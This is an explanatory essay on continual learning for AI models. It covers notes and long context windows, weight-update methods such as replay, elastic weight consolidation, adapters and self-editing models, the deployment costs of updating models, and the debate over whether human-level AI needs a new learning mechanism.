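François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, accepts settings that a company offers to all its customers but not software built for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An earlier case shows why he rejects such software, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played with hand-made software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in the adapted set-up, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

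These are excellent results for learning within a session, and Cotra values games as a measure of how much an agent improves over several hours of play. But the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same, and every action has a predictable, immediately visible effect. At work, policies may change, and the consequences of a mistake may not appear for months. The scores also don't show whether finishing fifty games would make a model quicker at the next one. The months Claude Opus 4.7 spent on Pokémon Red don't show this either, because they were a single attempt at one game.

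### Memory in products

In late 2024 Meta began letting its assistant remember details people shared in private chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). Anthropic says Claude can remember a team's processes, priorities and client needs, and it lets users switch this memory off. Transformer explains that Claude keeps this information in a separate database, and compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he cannot form new memories.

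Meta made larger claims in October 2026 for Muse Wonder, a model meant to power its personal agent. According to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, Meta defines the model's "active memory" as the ability to carry important information across conversations and retrieve what is relevant to the task. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, said the model could carry information across "days, weeks, months". Outsiders had not yet tested Meta's claims, according to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026). Even if Wang is right, remembering a user's preferences for months is mostly storage and retrieval.

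*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents get better at a job. It tests commercial agent software, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same job. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and the agent has to pass each before it sees the next. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents kept their notes and skills from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments.

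When agents could see what was wrong with a failed submission and try again, the median gain across 17 systems was only 5.3 percentage points. But the exam mixes learning with plain ability, since an agent that cannot do the second assignment also loses the remaining three. The headline comparison is between one submission and two, but comparing the same agent with and without its notes would be more informative about memory.

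### Whether notes are enough

*When Memories Get Good* uses some arithmetic to argue that notes are practical. If a model has a window of a million tokens and each task takes up half of it, 500,000 tokens are left for notes. A model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each would fill that space in 50 days. At only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days. By then the developer has probably released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. On this view, people need to store experience in the brain's long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind at once, and a model with a huge window may not need an equivalent.

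In the first version of this example, the model keeps one token for every 500 it processes, so it must choose well what to keep. The post suggests training models to do this. A model would finish a task and write notes, which new copies would use on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward would depend on how well they all did, with a penalty for long notes. The author has not tried it, but it needs only the reinforcement learning that developers already use.

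*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares learning with fixed weights to flight. Developers may not have to copy the way brains store experience, just as engineers built aeroplanes without copying flapping wings.

The strongest objection concerns tacit skill, which people cannot fully put into words. Dwarkesh Patel's example is learning the saxophone from written instructions. Similarly, an experienced editor can sense that a paragraph is in the wrong place, but a newcomer given a hundred of the editor's rules could still fall well short of that judgement. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, one reader suggests that a model could leave itself notes about where to look first for a certain kind of bug. The reply is that such notes fall short of the continual learning the post is about.

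A robot benchmark from November 2026 is a rough test of this kind of learning. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that nine models each had five practice runs per task with a simulated humanoid robot and could save instructions for later. They then attempted the task in an unfamiliar room. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100 and could play a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Across 90 trials with a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in total. Grasping seems hard to teach through written instructions, but the failures may also be partly due to the robot's controls. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10, with no change to the model.

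Results on ARC-AGI-3 complicate the objection. GPT-6 Astra's retained reasoning consists of messages it wrote to itself, so what it had learned about a game did survive in written form. The model performed worse when it had to reduce that reasoning to a few notes. This suggests that, at least in simple games, the loss comes more from omitting information than from putting it in writing.

The agent experiments support the same conclusion, though they used different models and tasks. When Mirtaheri and colleagues kept full records of past attempts, their agent got better at tasks it had never seen. The short rules in the banking experiment helped mostly when the same case recurred. Full records may preserve details that nobody would think to put in a rule, such as the order in which a good worker checks things. But they take up far more of the context window, and the longest sequence in the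 main experiment was only 44 tasks, whereas an employee's year might contain thousands.

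## Learning by changing the model's weights

Unlike a long context window, a lesson stored in the weights doesn't add to the computation needed for each answer, and it might capture skills that nobody can write down. But the same weights hold the model's other abilities, which an update could damage.

### Why new training damages old abilities

Let w stand for all of a model's weights and L(w) for its error on the training examples. The gradient ∇L(w) lists, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the step size. If the examples are all new, nothing in this formula preserves what the model learned from older ones.

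Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its answer to an old task is a, and the right answer is 2. Its answer to a new task is a + b, and the right answer is 6. After training on the old task, a = 2 and b = 0. Raising b to 4 would solve the new task without changing the answer to the old one. But increasing either weight reduces the squared error on the new task, (a + b − 6)², at the same rate, so gradient descent raises both equally. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.8 to each, and training ends near a = 4 and b = 2. The model now solves the new task but answers 4 instead of 2 on the old one.

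A neural network trained on one task and then another can forget the first, even when it has the capacity for both. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, and researchers have since found several ways to reduce it.

Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, so that the program minimises L_new(w) + L_old(w). In the example, raising a above 2 increases the error on the old task, so training moves a back towards 2 and ends at a = 2 and b = 4. But the developer has to keep the old data or generate a substitute, and processing it adds computation to every update.

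Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old data during the new training. It minimises L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², where L_new is the loss on the new task, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on weight i. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers. In the example, b has no effect on the old task, so its F is zero, and training again ends at a = 2 and b = 4. The weights of real networks rarely divide so neatly between tasks. If nearly every weight matters a little to many abilities, a penalty strong enough to protect the old abilities also blocks new learning.

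A low-rank adapter keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. B could be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096, for a total of 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. However, an active adapter can change the layer's response to old inputs as well as new ones, and a second adapter can interfere with the first.

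### Twenty facts, one at a time

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether such updates accumulate. They wrote 20 invented facts one after another into Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. In the main experiment, they trained an adapter on each fact and merged that adapter into the weights before moving on to the next fact. They then asked questions that were not in the training data. Some tested only recall, while others required the model to use the fact, such as working out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

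Some models were trained on the same statement in two formats, and others on 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked about it or drew out a consequence. After a single write, the models trained on the repeated statement could often recite the fact but not use it. They scored 26–28 percentage points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading, which accepted a bare statement of the fact. With varied examples, the difference was 3–4 points.

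O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation. They used a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt as a teacher, and trained the model to bring its next-word probabilities closer to the teacher's.

| Training for each of the 20 facts | Correct answers about the first 19 facts at the end |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on answers the model itself wrote | 27–31% |
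| Varied examples | 46% |

Whether a fact survived depended mostly on how the model learned the later facts. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more. The model answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly if the later ten came as repeated statements, and 44–48% if they came as varied examples. The form in which it learned the first fact made no clear difference. Repetition may do more damage because it moves the weights further, a difference the researchers did not control for.

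They also tried to reduce overlap between the updates with a penalty, λ Σ‖AᵢAₖᵀ‖², which is zero when the input directions that the new adapter k responds to are orthogonal to those of every earlier adapter i. The penalty cut the overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on questions that required using a fact was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement. Overlap was probably not the main cause of the forgetting, since it was already so low without the penalty.

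The updates also damaged unrelated abilities. Even with varied examples, the model's score on 100 general questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after the 20 writes. The original model, given the relevant fact in its prompt, answered 91% of questions correctly under lenient grading. For 20 sentences, then, putting notes in the prompt works far better than these methods.

### Replay and its limits

O'Neill and colleagues trained on each fact without replaying the earlier ones. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used replay in *In-Cell Learning*, where it had the largest effect of any single change they measured. After five later tasks, their model kept 19.3% of what it had learned from the first task without replay and 84.8% with it.

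Liu and colleagues' method works on compressed models. A 4-bit release stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and each block of weights shares a scale. Each code covers an interval of values. If neighbouring codes stand for 0.10 and 0.14, a value of 0.115 rounds to 0.10. The method adds to each weight an amount too small to move it out of its interval, so rounding the updated model gives back the released file. The addition has the form M·tanh(s·BA), where M is the room available in the interval, BA is a low-rank adapter and s is a fixed scaling factor. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the addition stays smaller than M.

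The method wrote 83–99% of a collection of real facts into the weights of published versions of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma. The models could also combine facts learned from separate sentences. It is not yet known whether a model that has learned a new programming library this way can use it to write programs that run.

Learning in sequence was still much worse than learning everything together. A model trained on 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them, while one trained in stages with replay recalled 31.0%. Each task also used up some of the room in the intervals. Re-rounding the model makes more room but produces a new file. In the longest test, the researchers taught six tasks to a model with 8 billion weights, re-rounding after every second task. At the end, the model retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier task. But its scores on newly taught tasks fell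 by about half, from 0.761 to 0.376 over one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 over another. Continual-learning researchers have long worried about this decline in the ability to learn new tasks, which they call loss of plasticity.

The researchers could not predict with a simple formula how much a model could absorb. An estimate based on Fisher information, the measure used in elastic weight consolidation, was wrong by a factor of up to 383.

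### Networks that update themselves while running

In these experiments, people stop the model, train it and start it again. In Google's Titans design, part of the network keeps training while the model reads, so no pause is needed. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a small memory network, M, for the more distant past. As in attention, each token xₜ produces a key kₜ and a value vₜ. Attention stores the pair unchanged, whereas the memory network adjusts its own weights to reduce the error ℓ = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖², so that it will return something close to vₜ when it receives kₜ. To read the memory later, the model passes a query through M without changing M's weights.

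The rule for writing to the memory has two parts:

Uₜ = μₜUₜ₋₁ − ηₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Uₜ

Each token can change the memory, but the size of the change depends on the gradient, which the researchers treat as a measure of surprise. If the memory already returns roughly the right value, the gradient is small and little changes. The accountant's remark about the supplier should therefore leave a larger trace than the hundredth routine invoice. The factor μ carries surprise over to later tokens, so the memory also stores the details that follow a surprising statement. The factor α sets the fraction of the memory erased at each token. If α were fixed at 0.001, about 37% of an old memory would remain after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. In Titans, the network sets μ, η and α from the text, so it can keep a memory through a long document or clear it when the subject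 changes.

Behrouz and colleagues tested models with 170 to 760 million weights, trained on 15 or 30 billion tokens. The largest is about a fifth the size of the model in the 20-fact experiment. Titans could find specific items in texts of more than 2 million tokens more accurately than the comparison models. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, confirms that the memory recovers some of the information lost when a model reads a text in chunks. But updating only the memory, with the rest of the network frozen, was not enough for meaningful learning. Titans also loses what it has stored when the context ends, so it would still lose the accountant's remark between Monday and Tuesday.

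*Nested Learning*, also from Google, describes a design called Hope that is meant to make some of this learning last. In a standard language model, attention responds to every new token, but the feed-forward blocks, which store much of the model's knowledge, stop changing when training ends. Hope replaces those blocks with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. Each block adds up the gradients from a set number of tokens and then changes its weights once. One block might update every thousand tokens and another every million.

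The argument is that a slower block may still hold what a fast block overwrites. In some versions, training can then pass that knowledge back through the fast block's starting weights. This is a reason to expect slower forgetting, but it isn't a guarantee, because the slow block eventually changes too. A single remark may also have almost no effect on a block that adds up gradients from a million tokens. The researchers tested Hope on learning a new language, recognising new categories and answering questions about unfamiliar texts, and they describe their designs as proofs of concept. One practical advantage is that a developer can start the blocks from an existing model's weights instead of training from scratch.

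A follow-up, *VisionHOPE* (September 2026), adapts part of the design to networks that process images. It uses Hope's self-modifying component, in which the network also learns its own rates of learning and forgetting. Unrestricted updates were unstable, so the researchers had to control the size of each step. *VisionHOPE* leaves out the blocks that update at different speeds, so it does not test the multi-speed memory, which matters most for retaining a job's lessons.

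### Models that edit weights directly

IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* reports that in November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had GPT-6 Astra read and rewrite the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights, without using gradients. Astra worked in a Python environment, where it could run the small model on practice problems up to 50 times. It found that the small model tended to repeat itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and traced the repetition to a signal produced by two layers. It then changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, to counteract that signal. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

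A later check makes the gain look less like new mathematical ability. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, reproduced the improvement, with a score of 52.1%, but the unedited model already scored 41.0% with its written reasoning switched off. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the model finish answers it could already more or less work out. Ordinary gradient training could also stop much of the looping. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a few minutes of training that changed just 140 well-chosen weights raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0%. Astra's edit did better than Syed's at the full limit, and combining it with a half-strength gradient edit gave 62.2%.

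Other tests support the same conclusion. Takehi's team tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom looped, and the best score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 editing sessions with Astra on two sizes of Qwen. Three attempts to improve the smaller model's mathematics gained 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. On the larger model, which has 9 billion weights, the edits changed scores on new questions by −1.1 to +3.0 points across seven tests. In six of the 16 sessions, Astra kept the original weights.

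*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) notes that the original edits uncover skills instead of adding them, but it also cites later work that wrote facts and an invented operator into Qwen models without gradients. The method may therefore teach models something new, at least on a small scale. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, says he thinks Astra's ability comes from its training data, which probably included reports of people doing similar experiments.

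*IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing information into weights without gradients, found most of this ability in Astra and one other frontier model, and almost none in open-weight models. But in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) got an open Qwen model with 27 billion weights to improve itself. The model received its own graded answers to practice problems. It could inspect its weights and internal activity, change the weights, and compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. The software blocked any attempt to compute gradients.

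In the main experiment, the model had eight sessions. The software tested each edit on practice problems the model had not been able to use before the model could submit it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, measured over eight answers per problem. It only added 0.5 to a timing setting in every layer of one type, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

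Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose without ever falling over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The model was therefore choosing between alternative repairs rather than building on earlier lessons. It also learned nothing about the world from these edits. As with Astra's edit, much of the benefit came from the model finishing its answers.

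A second experiment tested repair more directly. The researchers took a copy of the model and filled eight rows of one weight matrix with strong noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were wrong, found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The model had also altered 19 healthy matrices, and without those changes accuracy would have reached 55.0%. The diagnosis is impressive, but the researchers had planted a fault that they knew an edit could fix.

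### Why products do not update after every conversation

A product that learned separately from each user would need separate weights for each one. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so full copies for a million users would take 16,000 TB. An adapter with 40 million weights takes 80 MB, or 80 TB for a million users.

Separate weights also make the model slower to run. A chip normally reads the weights from memory once and uses them to produce the next token for many users at once. For 100 users of the 8-billion-weight model, that means reading 16 GB. With 100 separate copies, the chip would read 1,600 GB. With one shared model and 100 adapters, it would read 24 GB. Adapters make personal weights practical for some uses, but they limit how much the model can change for each user.

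A shared update avoids most of that cost and lets every user benefit from what one of them taught the model, but it also spreads mistakes. If the accountant is wrong about the supplier, the error affects other customers, and someone who wants to mislead the model could send the same false correction from hundreds of accounts. A developer can delete a bad note, but undoing a weight update is harder once later updates have built on it. Screening feedback helps only if the developer has another way to check what is true, and it rarely does for one company's prices.

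A shared update could also reveal one customer's confidential prices to another. If the model doesn't disclose them when tested, that is only weak evidence that the information is gone. O'Neill and colleagues found that when their models failed every question about a fact, the weights usually still held a trace of it. For those facts, the log-probability of the original statement kept a median of 69% of the increase that training had produced. The researchers did not show that anyone could recover the facts.

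According to Liu and colleagues, the biggest drawback of updating a deployed model is that earlier safety tests no longer apply. A safety review, a benchmark report or a regulator's approval refers to one exact set of weights. Their method keeps that version recoverable, but they note that its test results do not carry over to the updated model. Over a full cycle of updates, for example, the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 points, although the updates were supposed only to add knowledge. A hospital could easily spend more on repeating the approval process than on the training, while a consumer chatbot company that replaces its model every few months may worry more about serving costs.

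Automated tests would catch some of this damage. Fan and colleagues suggest evaluating each new version for safety as well as performance, and having a person confirm it before use. That could work for a weekly update to one shared model, but it could hardly work for millions of personal models that change every day.

### From small models to frontier models

The experiments that changed a language model's weights after release used models with at most 27 billion weights, and most used far smaller ones. It is unclear whether the results would be better at frontier scale. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the models with 4 and 9 billion weights only damaged themselves, so the ability to make a useful edit may well grow with size. Liu and colleagues found slightly better retention at 8 billion weights than at 1.7 billion, but the larger model used up the room in its intervals faster. In O'Neill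 and colleagues' tests, varied examples helped models use new facts about as much at 4 billion weights as at 8 billion.

Companies routinely change the weights of frontier models between releases, using data they have chosen and testing the result before anyone uses it. Frontier models can also repair much smaller models, as Astra did. But the public evidence that frontier models can learn during use comes from models whose weights stay fixed, such as Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

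No one has yet published an experiment in which a model of any size worked for months, had its weights updated from that experience, and then beat a fresh copy on unfamiliar cases without losing older abilities. The closest result comes from Mirtaheri and colleagues, who got a small gain by adding weight updates to an agent that already kept its past attempts in context.

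## Does human-level AI require a new way of learning?

The lack of such an experiment doesn't show that known methods would fail it. People who think AGI needs a new mechanism are claiming more than this, and their argument has three premises:

1. To match people across cognitive work, an AI has to get better at a job over months of doing it.
2. Notes, retrieval and long context windows cannot give a model with fixed weights that kind of improvement.
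3. More training of the current kind cannot give it either.

If all three are true, AGI can't arrive until someone invents something. This puts AGI far away only if the invention takes a long time, so a person could accept all three and still expect AGI within two years.

The argument also has a gap if "training of the current kind" excludes training after release, because existing methods allow such training, for example monthly fine-tuning on users' corrections.

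### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of the argument in June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had probably spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy up transcripts, pick clips and help draft essays for his podcast. He rated the tools five out of ten, but it bothered him more that he could not make them improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, without anyone having to build a training environment for each part of their job.

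Patel thinks people who keep refining a prompt are like a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next beginner. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. No beginner could read the teacher's notes and then play Charlie Parker, however good the notes became.

He accepts that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad until he rewrote a few paragraphs himself, and then they became useful. But the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often reversed improvements he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reasons for them.

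Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, told Patel to expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled completely. Patel guessed that in that case less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Progress did not stall, so nobody can check the guess, and it concerned models that are now far out of date.

AI companies spend heavily on practice environments that build particular skills into a model before release. Patel (2025) also argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

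Patel illustrates what the training leaves out with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this misses the difficulty, because it would not be worth building one training pipeline for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides, and another for that laboratory's next small task, when a person can learn both from a colleague's remarks.

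The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a model could be taught some skills in advance and still learn others on the job, as accountants do. A company might teach a model common skills once because that is cheaper than having every copy learn them. Patel accepts this for skills like using a web browser but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. Zvi Mowshowitz argues more simply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that companies use reinforcement learning because it works, whereas learning on the fly does not yet. He adds that anything a model did learn on the fly would have to be relearned whenever its developer replaced the model.

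A reader's reply at Dwarkesh Podcast poses a bigger problem for Patel's argument. The reader suggests that practice in enough different environments might teach a model how to learn, so the spending Patel calls pointless could be producing the ability he says is missing. The reader's proposed test is whether models trained in more environments learn unfamiliar tasks faster after release, without further training. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026, from below 1% to 100%, is consistent with this idea. But a good part of the rise came from changes in the software around the model, and the scores don't separate the effect of more environments from that of better models in general.

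### Whether the work requires it

If a model were better on its first day than an employee with ten years' experience, it would hardly matter to an employer that the model didn't improve on the job.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Patel's June essay that something other than learning on the job was holding AI back on most useful tasks. At the time, models could not match software engineers who had only three hours, too little time to learn much on the job. He thought the models failed because they were easily confused and bad at managing a task. That example no longer applies, because by April 2026 AI was completing three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. His reply described mid-2025 well, but learning on the job may become the main limit as developers remove the others.

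Mathematical results from 2026 are stronger evidence against the premise. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without anything like a mathematician's years of experience, and Anthropic's agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. However, mathematicians publish most of what they know, so a model can learn it in training, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Eleven days is also too short to show whether the agents would have been better at the job after a year, whatever notes they kept.

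Much of what a good office worker knows is not written down. A commenter on Patel's essay at Dwarkesh Podcast describes a designer who left a company after more than 1,000 hours of conversations there. The commenter expects a replacement to need 6 to 12 months to become as productive, and says even expert salespeople often need 12 to 24 months at a new company. These are one person's estimates, and an AI might need less time because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. The time saved would depend on how much of the knowledge had been written down.

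AI may be able to do AI research without learning the way people do. Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before AI can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. He thinks developers can make up for inefficient learning by building many practice environments, by using a lot of computation where feedback is scarce, and by training a model once and deploying many copies.

In December 2025 Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities would find the algorithm behind general intelligence, which people have sought for most of a century. Eleven months later he changed his mind. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and will then bring superintelligence by 2030. He had been watching AI's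 progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, and he cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

On 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still maintained that the missing learning abilities impair models' productivity, and he called it naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. But he no longer assumes a long delay. If AI can do AI research without learning the way an employee does, it may invent the missing method itself.

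A model could disprove the idea that human-level AI requires a new way of learning by outperforming employees with several years' experience in jobs that depend heavily on knowing one company's customers and habits. It would have to do this starting fresh every day, with nothing carried over except the company's ordinary files.

### Whether fixed weights are enough

In August 2026, Patel still thought that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people if it had to rely on text files passed between sessions (*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Dwarkesh Podcast). The agent experiments partly support him. Short written rules helped agents mostly with cases they had already seen, while full records of earlier attempts also helped with new ones.

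If records work better than rules, a model might need only a large enough context window. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes this as part of the AI companies' bet: if a new employee takes six months to become useful, the model could keep six months of work in its context. One reader of the June essay, who had worked on the problem for almost three years, would treat a whole career as a single session, but admits that today's windows are about a million times too short for a software engineer's career.

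If the context window is a million times too short to hold a career, a career must come to a trillion tokens, which seems high. At 40 million tokens a year, 40 years of reading comes to 1.6 billion. But the reader also reports that models gain a lot from the first few examples in the window and little from later ones. This is the more serious obstacle because cheaper memory would not remove it.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gave a more theoretical reason for doubt in his March 2026 essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Readers later debated the essay in the comments on a post at Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, and one took it to show that the current approach cannot overcome its limits.

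Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge. The game-playing program AlphaZero started from random weights and became an expert by playing against itself, with what it learned early on supporting what it learned later. Byrnes argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years of learning that turn a 15-year-old into a world expert. He also thinks that human geniuses sealed in a data centre for 100 years would found whole new sciences, but that language models with fixed weights could not. He believes that a model given a radically new science only as a textbook in its context window would be unable to understand the field, criticise it or build on it.

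Byrnes also argues that a network with fixed weights cannot imitate a long course of learning. Suppose a network watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, and is trained to predict that program's next move. The developer then freezes the network's weights. To imitate the whole course of learning, the network would have to reproduce, in its temporary calculations alone, what the other program achieved by repeatedly changing its weights. An ideal imitator that could consider every computable program would find the learning program itself, but a real network can only find the weights that come closest. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between.

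One commenter tries to strengthen this argument by calculating that a network with D layers can perform at most about D successive learning steps in one pass, however long its context window, whereas real learning may take millions. This limit applies only to a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token and can build on what it has written, so 10,000 tokens allow far more than D steps in a row. Byrnes says in a footnote that 10,000 passes would not change his argument, but he gives no calculation to support this.

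Another commenter offered a counterexample, a network that was trained to imitate a second program's attempts to learn and then improved faster than that program had. Byrnes replied that someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game opponent may then win in two, but only because they have learned that opponent's weak point, not how to learn. A better test would cut off the training data while the teacher was still improving and check whether the student went on to exceed anything it had seen. The commenter conceded that the published graph did not show this.

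Byrnes accepts that a model with fixed weights can imitate a small number of real learning steps, and that future models might reproduce what the sealed-off geniuses in his thought experiment do in one minute. Six months in a job falls between a minute and a century, and his argument doesn't settle whether that is too long for such a model to imitate. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games shows that a model can learn a fair amount without changing its weights, though the rules of those games are very simple compared with a new science.

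Researchers could turn his textbook example into a test by writing a textbook for an invented field, unlike anything in the training data, and seeing whether a model finds its mistakes and extends it. For ordinary jobs, a model with notes and a long context window would only need to improve as much over six months as new employees do.

Byrnes's argument applies only to models with frozen weights. If a company repeatedly collected a model's experience and trained the model on it, he says, any lasting learning would come from that loop. He believes such a loop could not work, but he treats that question as outside the essay's scope.

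### Whether more training would close the gap

Language models already learn from use, but slowly and indirectly. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that complaints about one version of ChatGPT influence how its developer trains the next, so the series of models learns even if no single model does. This does little to help the accountant, because developers' training plans probably won't cover the accountant's supplier.

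Greenblatt thinks the remaining gap is one of degree. In his account, a person at work notices that something went well or badly, from a colleague's feedback or from the result itself, and the brain then updates efficiently. Reinforcement learning could do much the same for a model. He says it currently works worse because models judge their own work unreliably and learn too little from each attempt. Unreliable judgement matters more once training uses it to assign rewards. For example, a video-editing model that scored its own cuts could drift towards cuts that scored well but bored the audience. Greenblatt says AI is improving in both respects, and that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast problems if someone made it easy to use.

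Kokotajlo, also replying to Patel, described how this might develop. Companies would add a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real jobs. He called the early version "janky" and expected better methods to replace it.

AI models learn from far more data than people do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Even 10 trillion is 50,000 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they learn about far more subjects than any adult and have neither a sense of touch nor an evolved brain to help them. But Dwarkesh Patel also notes that reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, whereas a student might practise a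 textbook problem once or twice.

Even if an AI differs from people only in how fast it learns, that difference can make it useless for a job. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten considers an AI that learns 100 times more slowly than a person. It would need 500 or 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a new colleague learns from 5 or 10, and no manager would provide that many. A developer can pool the experience of many customers to teach skills they all need, but some knowledge, such as how a company's supplier quotes prices, can be learned only from that company's invoices.

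Patel has another reason to doubt that scaling will be enough. Current reinforcement learning works best when a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Developers can easily arrange this for a software project, which they can copy exactly, but a live shopping site would detect the copies of the model and block them. Patel thinks this partly explains why AI has been slower to learn to operate a computer than to program one. Negotiations with customers are even harder to train on because they can't be rerun. Developers can build simulations, but that takes a lot of work, and employees learn without them.

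Richard Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed hope to remove the need for repetition. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Javed calls the lack of continual learning "absolutely an algorithmic gap". He says the programming tool Cursor has a limited form of continual learning, because its makers update the weights of some models using combined data from many users. Learning from a single job would require updating a whole model on one example at a time, which badly damages what it already knows.

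Sutton considers this forgetting "totally curable". Ordinary training uses the same step size η for every weight. He would give each weight its own step size and have the system learn these as it goes, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. In the earlier two-weight example, training on the new task moved a from 2 to 4, which made the model's answer to the old task wrong. If the step size for a were a hundredth of that for b, a would move only to about 2.04 while b rose to 3.96, and the model would solve both tasks almost exactly. In a real network, the difficulty is learning which weights should change slowly.

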